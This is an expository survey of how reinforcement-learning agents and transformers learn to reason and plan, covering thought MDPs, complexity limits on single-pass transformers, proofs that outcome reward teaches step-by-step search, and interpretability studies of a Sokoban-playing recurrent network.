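All of the thought MDP results assume that the environment stays still while the agent thinks. If it drifts from s to another state s″ during a thought, thinking is worth γ · E[v_π(s″, τ′)], and the agent has to weigh the benefit of better judgement against what it may lose by waiting. In the earlier example, one thought raised the value from 0.3 to 0.8. Suppose there is only a 30 percent chance that the opportunity remains after the thought, and the value is zero if it doesn't. With γ = 0.9, thinking is then worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216, which is less than the 0.3 from acting immediately, so the agent should act without thinking first.

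Drift can also work in the agent's favour. A robot at the edge of a busy road may do best to stand still until there is a gap in the traffic. If standing still and thinking are the same action, an optimal policy will sometimes "think" just to wait, and Proposition 4 no longer holds. Theorem 5 also becomes uninformative, because the agent may select a thought that doesn't improve its judgement. An experimenter could separate waiting from thinking by adding an idle action that doesn't change the thought state and checking whether the agent still prefers to think.

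*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) formalizes the problem of planning while the world changes. One example is a Mars rover planning as a sandstorm approaches. At each step, the rover either follows its planner's current recommendation or does nothing while the planner keeps running, and the world may change in either case. Deciding optimally when to plan is, in theory, not much harder than solving the original planning problem. But this result has little practical use, because the rover might have to run its planner to the end to find out whether running it was worthwhile. Deciding also takes time, so the rover would then have to decide how long to spend on that decision.

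Lin notes that if the agent does not know in advance how its planner will progress, choosing between thinking and acting becomes a reinforcement learning problem, and rejects this approach as impractical for a planner that has to work on new problems immediately. Model-free training in a thought MDP uses this approach. The agent learns how much to think over many training episodes in which it thinks too much or too little, and afterwards it only has to consult its policy.

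Current language models can do much worse when the world changes while they think. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested them on three simple games: crossing a road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game advanced after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had finished thinking. If the model had no move ready, the game used a default, such as carrying straight on. A planning agent that used DeepSeek-R1 with no limit on its thinking scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens, and 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. In the snake game, the snake had often moved by the time the agent had a plan, and following the plan could steer it into a wall.

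A fast agent built on DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in long reasoning, kept up under time pressure. But its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder, because it grabbed whatever was nearest and walked into traps. Running both models at once worked best, with the fast one choosing moves while reading the slow one's unfinished reasoning. This combination still scored 0.58 under the tightest time limit. Hanna and Corrado mention but do not analyse a similar alternative, in which the policy picks an environment action and a thought action at the same step.

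In that system, Wen and colleagues chose by hand how to divide time between the two models. They also tried cutting R1 off when its time ran out, and it scored 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the fast agent. Most of the interrupted reasoning ended without a move. R1 had learned to reason on questions with no time limit, and it did not reliably shorten its thinking when the game continued while it reasoned.

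## Can rewarding only the final answer teach step-by-step reasoning?

Hanna and Corrado's optimal agent never thinks because it already has the right action for every state. A real network may be unable to represent such a policy. Some problems need more sequential steps than a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can carry out before producing its next token. Writing out its working gives the transformer the extra steps it needs. Recent proofs show that rewarding only the final answer can teach very small transformers to use these extra steps, if some of the training problems are easy.

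### What a single pass can't compute

A transformer sends its input through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position in the text gathers information that the previous layer computed at earlier positions. A longer question adds parallel computation but no layers, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

Suppose a question lists instructions for rearranging five cups, such as "swap the first and third", and asks for the final order. A person could write down the order after each instruction, but a network answering in a single pass can't. It can save steps by merging neighbouring instructions into one, then merging the results in pairs, and so on. Eight instructions take 3 rounds of merging, 128 take 7, and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows slowly, but a network has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough list will need more rounds than it can perform.

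Some long calculations have a shortcut. If every instruction moved all the cups along by some number of places, the order of the instructions wouldn't matter, and the network could add up the moves. But order does matter when instructions can rearrange the cups in any way, and nobody has found a comparable shortcut for that case.

Complexity theorists state this in terms of circuits, networks of simple logic gates. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. The class NC1 restricts AND and OR gates to a few inputs each, but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length, much like the merging method. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one pass of a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in TC0, if the precision of its numbers grows only logarithmically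 with the input length. The cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if a single pass could solve it at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

Most theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it, so the limit on single passes is conditional. Proofs of this kind are very hard to find. *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (November 2026) includes a proof that some problems solvable in polynomial time need slightly more than a linear number of two-input gates. This is a much weaker result than showing that a problem needs more than polynomially many.

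Writing avoids the limit because each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass. A model that writes T tokens therefore runs T passes in sequence on the question. Merrill and Sabharwal and, separately, Li and colleagues showed in 2024 that a transformer that writes polynomially many tokens can solve problems that no single pass can. In the cup problem, the model writes the current order after each instruction, and each token requires only one easy update.

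The number of written steps has to grow with the length of the question. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, prove that any procedure with a constant number of passes is still a constant-depth circuit, so a fixed allowance of, say, ten extra tokens doesn't help once questions are long enough. They also consider average accuracy, since a network that failed only on rare, contrived questions would hardly need to think. In a version of the cup problem with 60 possible final orders, such a circuit can do no better on long lists than guessing, which is right about 1 time in 60, again assuming that the classes differ.

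Their experiments with small transformers fit this well. Networks that had learned to write the running result solved lists of every length tested, from 8 to 128 instructions. Networks that had to answer immediately did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only raised the length at which they failed. When He and colleagues trained networks to write a set number of intermediate steps, the networks needed one step per instruction to succeed. Networks trained with three common policy-gradient algorithms also needed their intermediate steps, and their accuracy dropped to chance when He and colleagues erased those steps.

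This changes what follows from Proposition 4. In the cup problem, a policy that names the right order at once exists as a mathematical function, and it would beat any policy that thinks first. But if no network of the given depth can represent that function, the agent's alternative to thinking is guessing, which is worth about 0.017. With a discount factor of 0.9, writing 32 correct steps and then answering is worth about 0.034, so thinking is better. For 128 steps the value falls to about 0.000001, and the agent should guess. With a discount factor of 0.99, those 128 steps would be worth 0.28, so thinking would again be better. An optimal agent that is limited to what its network can compute may therefore keep thinking before it answers, even after it has finished learning.

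The circuit argument is about how difficulty grows with length, so it rarely shows that a particular question can't be answered in a single pass. It also doesn't explain the failures in Hanna and Corrado's addition test. Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle add five four-digit numbers in one pass. The models failed because of what they had learned in training, not because their depth was fixed.

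### How far ahead a fixed network can look

A network with a fixed number of layers can still do a lot. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies networks that look for a path from one node of a graph to another, writing down each node they visit. The basic method is depth-first search, which follows one route until it reaches a dead end, then backs up to the last node with an untried edge.

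Ma and Sojoudi show how to add look-ahead to depth-first search. Before each move, their network checks whether any unvisited neighbour leads to the target within a set number of moves. If one does, the network moves there; otherwise it continues with ordinary depth-first search. A network with k layers (k ≥ 3) can look 1 + 2^(k−3) moves ahead, which is 2 moves for 3 layers, 5 for 5 layers and 129 for 10 layers.

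The distance grows so fast because each extra layer doubles it. Once the network has computed which nodes are within four moves of every node, it can combine these sets to find everything within eight. This method works like merging the cup instructions in pairs, and it has the same limit. A 10-layer network of this design can search 129 moves ahead however large the graph is, so a large enough graph will have targets beyond its reach. To find those, the network has to search by writing.

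Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights themselves and proved that they work, which doesn't show that training would find them. The network also needs to be wider for graphs with more nodes, and its yes-or-no test doesn't find the shortest route. In a separate proof, they show that a two-layer network can learn ordinary depth-first search, without the look-ahead, from worked traces that give the correct next step each time. A model trained on outcome reward gets no such traces. It has to produce its own steps, and the reward comes only at the end, based on whether they led to the right answer.

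### Two chains and one right end

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that outcome reward can be enough, using a task simple enough to analyse in full. The question describes two separate chains of n numbered vertices by listing their links in any order, and then names a starting vertex. The model has to name the last vertex of the chain that contains it. For example, the links might be

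5→1, 7→2, 8→3, 4→5, 2→8, 1→6, with starting vertex 7.

The chains are 7→2→8→3 and 4→5→1→6, and the correct answer is 3, the end of the first chain. The model writes one vertex at a time, and the episode ends when it writes 3 or 6. It gets a reward of 1 for writing 3 and 0 for writing 6. Writing any other vertex gives no reward, much like a thought action, and the model can stop at any point by writing 3 or 6.

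Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that, if the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this task at every length in a single step. Their proof turns a version of the cup problem into a question about chains. A single layer is enough if the transformer writes out its steps.

They distinguish three kinds of step. From 2 in the example, writing 8 is a forward step, writing 7 is a backward step, and writing any vertex of the other chain is a switch. The efficient solution takes only forward steps. But the reward doesn't depend on length, so very inefficient solutions can earn just as much. For example, a model that usually steps backward, occasionally steps forward, and almost never switches would wander up and down the correct chain for a long time but still finish at the right end. The question is which solution training finds.

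The network in the proof is a transformer with a single simplified attention layer. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. This network gives every link in the question one of three scores: one for links that leave the current vertex (the one written last), another for links that enter it, and a third for all other links. It adds each link's score to the vertices at both ends, and vertices with higher totals are more likely to come next. Since the vertex numbers are random and the network starts with no preference among them, these three scores describe its whole behaviour. Raising the score for outgoing links makes forward steps more likely at every point of every chain.

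The proof also assumes that, before training, the model is more likely to step forward than backward by some fixed margin. This stands for what a real model would have learned in pretraining. Switches must also have a minimum probability, because a model that never switched would always reach the right end, and training would have nothing to fix.

### Why easy problems matter

A problem is easy if the starting vertex is close to the end of its chain. Theorem 2 of Ran-Milo and colleagues covers training sets in which a share c of the problems are easy, meaning that they start within some fixed distance of the end. After a training time of order

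n² / (c · ε²),

every step the model takes is a forward step with probability at least 1 − ε. This holds even for starting positions that never appeared in training. By this bound, doubling the length of the chains makes training up to four times as long, and halving the share of easy problems makes it up to twice as long.

Theorem 3 covers training sets in which every problem requires the model to cross at least some fixed fraction of the chain. In that case the model's behaviour stays within ε of where it started until at least time

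ε² · e^(κn),

where κ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on n. If κ were 0.1, for instance, going from chains of 100 to chains of 200 would multiply this minimum time by about 22,000.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose the model steps forward with probability 0.5, and any other step leaves it with an even chance of finishing at either end. From two steps away, it has a 1 in 4 chance of going straight to the correct end. Half of the remaining runs get there by luck, so it succeeds 62.5 percent of the time. From 20 steps away, the chance of 20 forward steps in a row is about one in a million, so the model reaches the correct end about 50.00005 percent of the time.

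If the probability of a forward step increases to 0.51, accuracy rises by about half a percentage point on the two-step problem but by only about 0.00002 of a point on the 20-step problem. Policy gradient changes the parameters in proportion to differences like these, so training on the hard problem barely changes them. The model still earns a reward half the time on hard problems, but the reward hardly depends on how it reasons. The untrained gridworld agent, by contrast, failed because it almost never found a reward.

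The actual proof is more careful. A single backward step doesn't necessarily spoil a run, because the model may turn round again. What spoils it is a "long jump", a move that changes the distance to the end by two or more. After a long jump, the symmetry of the two chains makes both ends equally likely. If h is the probability of at least one long jump and q is the probability of a right answer without one, then

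chance of a right answer = (1 − h) · q + ½ · h.

When every problem is long and switches are reasonably common, h is almost 1, and it stays there if the policy changes slightly.

Easy problems help with hard ones because the same score controls forward steps everywhere. Suppose training on easy problems raises the probability of a forward step to 0.95. An unbroken run of 20 steps then happens 36 percent of the time. A further increase to 0.96 would add about 4 percentage points to accuracy on the 20-step problem, so the hard problems now provide a useful signal of their own.

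Theorem 2's guarantee applies to each step, so with ε = 0.01 the model goes straight to the end of a 20-step chain only about 82 percent of the time. Reaching 98 percent requires ε = 0.001, which makes the bound on training time 100 times as large. The theorem also requires every problem to be either easy or quite hard. Ran-Milo and colleagues think this condition comes from their method of proof, and their experiments succeed without it.

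### Arithmetic problems for a language model

To test whether this holds for larger networks, Ran-Milo and colleagues had models solve systems of equations in which some variables depend on others, and find the value of one variable. The reward depended on the final answer and on following the required format. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a general language model with 3 billion parameters, and a model they had pretrained on worked solutions to easier problems of the same kind. They trained each model either on only the hardest problems or on an even mixture of difficulties, then tested it on the hardest problems.

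| Model | Hardest test level | Trained on that level only | Trained on all levels up to it | Trained on lower levels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15 | 52.9% | 96.2% | 91.6% (levels 1–10) |
| Model pretrained on easier problems | 20 | 43.15% | 84.77% | 78.68% (levels 1–17) |

In the last column, Qwen did far better on level 15 after training only on levels up to 10 than after training on level 15 alone. Easy problems still helped when Ran-Milo and colleagues kept the number of difficulty levels, the share of the hardest problems and the amount of training the same, so the benefit didn't come simply from variety. The models trained only on hard problems had levelled off, so longer training wouldn't have helped them. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from a different family, showed the same pattern. But training only on very simple problems also failed, so a useful mixture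 has to include some harder ones.

Ran-Milo and colleagues say the models trained only on hard problems fail entirely to generalize. That seems too strong for a model that gets 52.9 percent of these problems right. Theorem 3 predicts almost no change in behaviour, so these results would match it closely only if the models had scored about the same before training. The results are good evidence that easy problems help, but weaker evidence that they help for the reason given in the proof.

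Ran-Milo and colleagues also examined how the trained Qwen model solved a simpler version of the task, in which the relevant variables form a single chain. They had a language model label 100 correct solutions. In 98 of them, Qwen used the efficient procedure of tracing the chain back from the variable in the question to a known value and then calculating forward. This may be less surprising than it looks, because the sample included only correct solutions and, as they note, calculating without first finding the chain seems much harder. There may have been few other ways to get these problems right.

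### Learning to back out of a dead end

Following a chain requires no choices, because each vertex has only one successor, but most reasoning involves some trial and error. In *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove that a small transformer can learn to search a branching tree when rewarded only for finding the goal.

The agent starts at the root of a tree in which every junction has k branches. The goal is at one of the leaves, where the branches end. The agent sees only which node it is at and whether that node is a junction, a wrong leaf or the goal, and it remembers everything it has done. It can go down any branch or back up. The episode ends without reward if the agent repeats a move at the same node or tries an impossible move, such as going up from the root.

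The moves here are ordinary environment actions, so the agent searches by going to places and coming back, not by imagining them. It needs no model for this because it can undo a move in the environment itself. A language model does something similar in its written reasoning when it tries an approach, finds that it fails, and returns to an earlier point.

The transformer has two attention heads, parts of the network that look up different information in the history. Head 1 finds the branches the agent has already tried at the current node and lowers their scores. Head 2 uses the node's type to raise the score for going up at a wrong leaf and lower it at a junction. The table shows how the two heads combine at a junction with three branches, using illustrative numbers that follow Yang and colleagues' construction.

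| Situation | Each untried branch | Each tried branch | Going up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, nothing tried | 2 | – | −6 |
| Junction, one branch tried | 2 | −58 | −6 |
| Junction, all three tried | – | −18 | −6 |
| Wrong leaf | – | – | 6 |

The agent almost always picks the option with the highest score, breaking ties at random. At a junction it therefore chooses among the untried branches. Once it has tried them all, it goes up only because every other option scores even lower, since no part of the network directly detects that the branches have all been tried. The result is depth-first search with the branches in random order.

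All the adjustable weights start at zero, so the agent at first moves completely at random. It trains first on trees of depth 1, where the root leads straight to the leaves. With three branches, a random first move finds the goal in such a tree a quarter of the time. The agent trains on these trees until it almost always succeeds. It learns to back out of wrong leaves and not to repeat itself, but it still does badly on deeper trees. With k branches, its success rate at depth l is at most of order 1/k^(l−1), or roughly 1 in 27 for three branches and a depth of 4.

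The problem is that the agent has never had to go up from a junction, because the only junction in a depth-1 tree is the root, where going up ends the episode. Head 1 also divides its penalty among all the branches the agent has tried. In the table, the total penalty is 60. If it were 15, a single tried branch would score −13, low enough for the agent to avoid it. But with all three tried, each would score −3, and the agent would repeat a branch when it should go up.

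The second stage of training corrects this with trees of depth 2. Yang and colleagues freeze most of the weights and train only the ones that set Head 1's penalty. They prove that the agent then succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε on trees of any depth up to a chosen maximum L, wherever the goal is. The agent never has to train on deep trees, but the bound on training time for this stage grows in proportion to k^L, so a guarantee for deeper trees requires much longer training on shallow ones. In a simulation with three branches, they trained the agent for 1,000 iterations at depth 1 and 49,600 at depth 2, then tested it on trees up to depth 4. The results broadly matched the theory.

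Without discounting, every search that is certain to find the goal earns the same reward, however long it takes. Discounting makes the order of search matter when some branches are more likely than others to lead to the goal. If two branches have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an agent that tries the more likely one first finds the goal on its first move 70 percent of the time and on its third move otherwise (down, up, down). With a discount factor of 0.9 per extra move, its expected reward is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.943, compared with 0.867 for the opposite order. Yang and colleagues prove that, for a discount factor close enough to 1, the best policy always tries the branches at each junction in order of probability, starting with the most likely. A smaller discount factor could presumably make it worthwhile to abandon an unlikely part of the tree before searching all of it.

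The proof shows that this ordered search is the best policy, but not that training will find it. The evidence for that comes from simulations with trees up to depth 3, in which the agent learned to try the likelier branches first.

### From small proofs to large models

These proofs show how a policy becomes good in the first place, which the thought MDP takes for granted. In the chain task, the initial policy is poor, and training turns its slight preference for forward steps into a reliable procedure. Yang and colleagues' agent starts without even a slight preference.

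The transformer's design helps it a lot. Yang and colleagues arrange its history so that each entry contains a node, the move made there, the next node and that node's type. They also fix most of the attention weights at zero, so Head 1 can match only nodes and Head 2 only types. Training then has to find the right strengths for connections that are already in suitable places, whereas an ordinary transformer has to discover these connections among a huge number of useless ones. The network in the chain proof gets similar help, because only its attention scores are trained and it can write only vertices.

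Both proofs use exact gradients, averaged over every possible question and every run of the model. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of runs, and the noise could easily hide a signal as small as the one from the 20-step problem. This probably makes the lack of easy problems more serious in practice. The positive results seem to depend less on exact gradients. Yang and colleagues' simulations used samples of 256 runs at a time. Ran-Milo and colleagues trained their small transformer on sampled runs, without the special starting weights or the ban on writing other tokens, and it still learned to follow the chain.

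A bigger obstacle is that an easy problem in both tasks needs the same steps as a hard one, only fewer of them, which isn't true of many easy problems in mathematics. A school exercise may have little in common with an olympiad problem except the notation, and neither proof implies that practice on one would help with the other. In real training, somebody also has to choose the mixture of problems. Outcome reward never specifies which step to take, but a well-chosen sequence of problems provides some of that information indirectly, because it lets the model master each skill before having to combine it with others.

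Yang and colleagues say that the closest work to theirs is by Wang and colleagues (2026), who analyse policy gradient and another model-free method, Q-learning, for language models that plan by writing out a path. In Wang and colleagues' setting, the graph is fixed and the reward can also depend on whether each step follows a real link, which gives the model more guidance than rewarding only the outcome. In related work, Huang and colleagues (2026) study how training with verifiable rewards changes a transformer that writes its own solutions.

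A better starting policy can partly replace easy problems. If pretraining has raised the probability of a correct step to 0.95, a 20-step problem is useful from the start of training, because the model completes all 20 steps without a mistake 36 percent of the time. A large pretrained model such as the one used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero may therefore be able to learn from problems that would teach a weaker model nothing. Longer problems are still difficult, because at 0.95 per step the chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake is about 1 in 29,000.

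## Can planning form inside a network that was given no planning machinery?

The transformers in these proofs reason by writing out one step at a time. A network that plays a puzzle usually can't write out steps, so any planning has to happen in its internal activity before each move. The best-studied example is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which Guez and colleagues trained to play Sokoban. Other researchers have since found and altered plans inside such networks, and traced part of the planning procedure to individual weights. This is strong evidence that planning can arise without planning machinery, but nearly all of it comes from Sokoban and from networks whose layout suits that puzzle.

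### Why Sokoban needs foresight

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward. The player can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and a box against a wall can only slide along that wall. Even pushing the nearest box straight to the nearest target can block a corridor that another box needs.

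The playable area in these studies is 8 by 8 squares. Without walls, a board of that size allows about 38 million arrangements of a player and four boxes, and every level has different walls. Sokoban is also PSPACE-complete, so theorists don't expect any fast method to solve every level as boards get larger. This implies little about typical small levels, many of which are easy.

Guez and colleagues built a public collection of levels, including 900,000 ordinary ones for training. To find harder ones, they trained a small DRC and erased its memory after every step, so that it couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. It still solved about 95 percent of ordinary levels, so a high score on those is weak evidence of planning. The collection's medium levels are a better test, because each is a new level that this network failed to solve in ten attempts.

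The agent gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for each box it pushes off a target and a small amount for every step.

### A memory laid out like the board

The DRC's memory has the same layout as the board. In each of the network's three layers, every square has its own set of 32 numbers. Each update recalculates a square's numbers from the current picture of the board, the numbers already there, and those at neighbouring squares. It uses the same weights at every square, which is called convolution. The "LSTM" in the name refers to a standard memory network that learns what to keep and what to overwrite.

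The network updates its three layers in turn, and does this three times before each move. Each pass through the layers is one tick, so there are nine updates per move. The memory then carries over, so the network can continue from where it left off. Most information travels only one square per update, but a shortcut also gives every square a rough summary of the whole board.

The network is trained with an actor-critic method and has two outputs, a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the current state's value (the critic). Training adjusts the policy much as REINFORCE does, with the critic's estimate as the baseline. It estimates the return by adding the rewards from a stretch of play to the critic's value estimate for the state where that stretch ends, so it doesn't have to wait for the end of a level. The procedure doesn't require the network to predict the next board, and no reward depends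 on whether the network represents its future moves.

### Results against networks built to plan

Guez and colleagues compared the DRC with several other networks on ordinary levels that none of the networks had trained on. Some of the other networks had a built-in planning procedure.

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Parameters | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
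|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC | None | 2.0 million | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (a very deep network without memory) | None | 52.6 million | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 2.1 million | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | A learned model that imagines futures | 7.8 million | 21% | 84% |
| Flat LSTM | None | 2.2 million | 5% | 74% |
| ATreeC | Layers shaped like a search tree | 3.3 million | 1% | 57% |
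| Value iteration network | Repeated value updates across a map | 0.06 million | 12% | 56% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the specialized networks. I2A had reached 90 percent in its original study, under different training conditions, and the value iteration network was tiny. On a simple navigation task, which suits it much better, the value iteration network solved 80 percent of levels after a million steps, compared with 30 percent for the DRC, though the DRC finished slightly ahead, at 99 percent to 97. The table shows that a network can play Sokoban very well without built-in planning, but it doesn't show that the DRC plans.

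The DRC trained on levels with four boxes, and its success rate fell by only 3.5 percent on levels with seven. A smaller version with one layer and one tick lost 18.5 percent, and an earlier study of I2A reported a loss of 34 percent. When training used only 10,000 levels, the performance gap between familiar and new levels was 6.5 percent for the full DRC and 33.5 percent for the smaller one.

The networks did worse with only 1,000 training levels, even on the levels they had trained on. Guez and colleagues think that a larger collection provides a natural curriculum because it has enough easy levels to help the agent learn harder ones. This fits the role of easy problems in the chain and tree proofs.

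Forcing the DRC to stand still at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute, raised its success on medium levels by about 5 percent. A flat LSTM, which has a memory but no map of the board, didn't improve. This suggests that the network's layout matters a great deal. A DRC applies the same weights to every square, so it has to learn only once that a box pushed to the right ends up one square to the right. A flat network may have to learn this separately for each part of the board. The DRC's designers gave it no search procedure or model, but they did choose a structure that makes moves on a grid easy to represent.

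### Walking in circles to gain time

The DRC can't change the number of ticks per move, but it can get more ticks by wasting moves. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that their DRC often walks in a small loop without touching a box. They recorded 13,702 of these loops on medium levels. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1 in their version of the game, so the loops look like mistakes.

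Experiments suggest that most of the loops are useful. The loops usually begin in the first five steps of a level, when the agent has had little time to work out a solution. Forcing the agent to stand still for the first six steps removed about 75 percent of the early loops. Replacing an individual loop with the same number of idle steps left the agent's next 30 or more moves unchanged in at least 60 percent of levels.

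They also trained new agents that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. As the penalty for standing still fell, the agents did it more often, while the total number of steps spent looping or standing still stayed roughly constant. This is what we would expect if the loops were useful because they gave the agents extra time, rather than because of the movement itself. A few of the loops do seem accidental.

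Reward could favour a loop. A two-step loop reduces the reward by 0.2 and finishing a level adds 10, so ignoring the discount, the loop is worthwhile whenever it raises the chance of finishing by more than 2 percentage points. The discount raises this threshold somewhat. Guez and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.97, so two steps of delay reduce the value of all later rewards by about 6 percent.

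A loop is close to a thought action in Hanna and Corrado's sense, because it doesn't move the boxes and changes only the network's memory. Unlike a thought action, it carries a direct penalty as well as causing a delay. The agent has a lasting reason to think because it needs more updates than one move allows, whereas the agent in their corridor example pauses to switch to a better sub-policy that it already has.

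Taufeeque and colleagues measured how much extra time helped throughout training by comparing success with eight idle steps and with none. Most of the benefit appeared in the first 70 million steps of a two-billion-step run, and it grew slightly until about 200 million steps. After that, it was stable on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. They speculate that the network was learning when to pause by itself, so forced pauses helped less.

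In the finished network, six idle steps raised success on medium levels by 4.7 percent, but performance dropped slightly beyond 16 idle steps. The agent could solve some levels only with the six extra steps. Without them, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early on these levels. Extra time therefore seems to help mainly by preventing hasty pushes.

### Reading the plan

All of this evidence concerns behaviour. Bush and colleagues applied their mechanistic test to a DRC they had trained for 250 million steps. For each square, their probes had to predict the direction of the agent's next approach and the direction of the next box push, with four directions and "never" as the options for each.

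Bush and colleagues' simplest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and have 160 adjustable weights. The researchers trained them on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Since the right answer for most squares is "never", a probe could be highly accurate by always giving that answer. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and counted all five possible answers equally.

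A probe might also compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To check this, the researchers trained similar probes on the raw picture of the board, which did far worse. For probes that read the network's memory, adding the eight surrounding squares made little difference, so the network apparently stores its plans for a square at that square.

To see how the plans developed, they made the agent stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The F1 score, which measures how well the decoded plan matches what the agent does later, rose over the ticks when averaged across 1,000 levels. A rising score doesn't strictly mean that the plan is getting better, but this agent solves 97.3 percent of new ordinary levels, so a plan that matches its moves is usually a good one.

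Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kind of improvement with their own probes and connected it to the loops. On hard levels, the F1 score was about 51 percent at the start of a loop and 68 percent at similar times outside loops. It rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 outside them. The agent therefore tends to walk in circles when its plan is poor, and the plan improves faster while it does.

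An example from Bush and colleagues suggests that the DRC also evaluates its plans. In one level, the decoded plan is at first to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This is impossible, because the box would block the corridor and the agent couldn't get behind it to push it sideways. Within a few ticks, the plan changes to a longer route that works. The paper shows several such cases, along with levels in which the network changes its plan when walls appear or disappear. The examples are persuasive, but they come from levels designed to make plans easy to see.

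### Changing the plan

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In some levels the agent has to walk to the part of the board with the boxes, and in others it has to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. During play, they added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's memory at squares on the short route, and the probe's pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

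The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind. As a comparison, they added random patterns of similar strength.

| Layer changed | Agent's route: probe pattern | Agent's route: random pattern | Box's route: probe pattern | Box's route: random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

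The random patterns changed the agent's route surprisingly often. At layer 3, their success rates varied so much (a standard deviation of 37.9 points) that at least one of the five must have worked in more than two-thirds of the levels. With only two routes, any strong disturbance on one may send the agent along the other. The box results at layer 3 are more convincing, because random patterns almost never worked in that test. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route, which suggests the intervention changed the plan and not just the next move.

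In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 24,000 positions from standard hard levels. Changing the planned direction of a box had the intended effect 49.3 percent of the time. The success rate rose to 82.5 percent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. With the probe for the agent's own movements, the corresponding rates were only 7.1 and 20.7 percent, even though that probe predicted the movements fairly well (an F1 score of 72.3 percent).

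The network seems to first compute where the boxes should go, and the agent's path mostly follows from that. This would explain why a probe can predict the path without controlling it.

Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The copies with clearer plans gained more from five idle steps. This is what we would expect if the network used extra time to improve its plans. But the correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions, because many abilities improve together early in training.

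### From plans to weights

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues examined the weights of the DRC from the 2024 study. The network's memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 maps of the board, called channels. They inspected all 96 and found that many have a simple meaning. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right from there.

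The researchers call 59 of these channels "path channels". Twenty represent the movement of boxes, ten represent the movement of the agent, and 29 combine several directions. The other 37 include channels for target positions and the next move, as well as 21 whose meaning they couldn't identify.

To test this division, they erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier steps, then let the network recalculate those channels from the current board. This lowered the success rate on medium levels by 57.6 percent when done to the 59 path channels and by 10.5 percent when done to the other 37. Because the groups differ in size, they also tried 37 randomly chosen path channels, and success fell by 41.3 percent. The path channels therefore hold most of the long-term plan, but not all.

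Editing the channels directly also controlled the agent better than the earlier probes had, since those had picked up some channels that merely happened to vary with the plan. Changes to the box channels redirected the agent 86.3 percent of the time, and changes to the agent channels 53.2 percent. The test didn't exclude positions in which the agent was pushing a box, where the agent channels have no effect.

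Some channels represent moves in the next ten steps or so, and others represent moves up to about 50 steps away. The network uses both kinds when two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the second push in a long-term channel until the first box has passed, then copies it to a short-term one.

### How the network builds a path

Suppose a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. When the level starts, weights that respond to boxes and targets put positive values in the path channels at nearby squares. Other weights, the "plan extension kernels", then lengthen these paths by one square at each update. In the "box right" channel, a path grows to the right from the box and to the left from the target. The weights that let a path turn are weaker, so paths tend to continue straight for as long as they can.

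Because paths grow from both ends, a 12-square route needs about six rounds of extension instead of 12. Bush and colleagues had already suspected this two-way search from watching decoded plans, and the weights confirm it. The team also saw the network extend plans for several boxes at once.

When a path reaches a wall, the network puts a negative value there, which stops the path from growing. The extension weights carry negative values as well as positive ones, so they spread the negative value back along the path, erasing the last few squares and allowing another route to form. In one level, a path grew back from the target, went up a corridor, turned, and hit a wall. The network erased part of it and found the correct route from an earlier junction.

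Taufeeque and colleagues then forced the values at that wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through it. They made the same kind of change at positions from 512 levels where the network seemed to be erasing part of a path. The change prevented the erasure 85.1 percent of the time in long-term channels and 48.9 percent in short-term ones. They think the short-term figure is lower because negative values have other uses in those channels.

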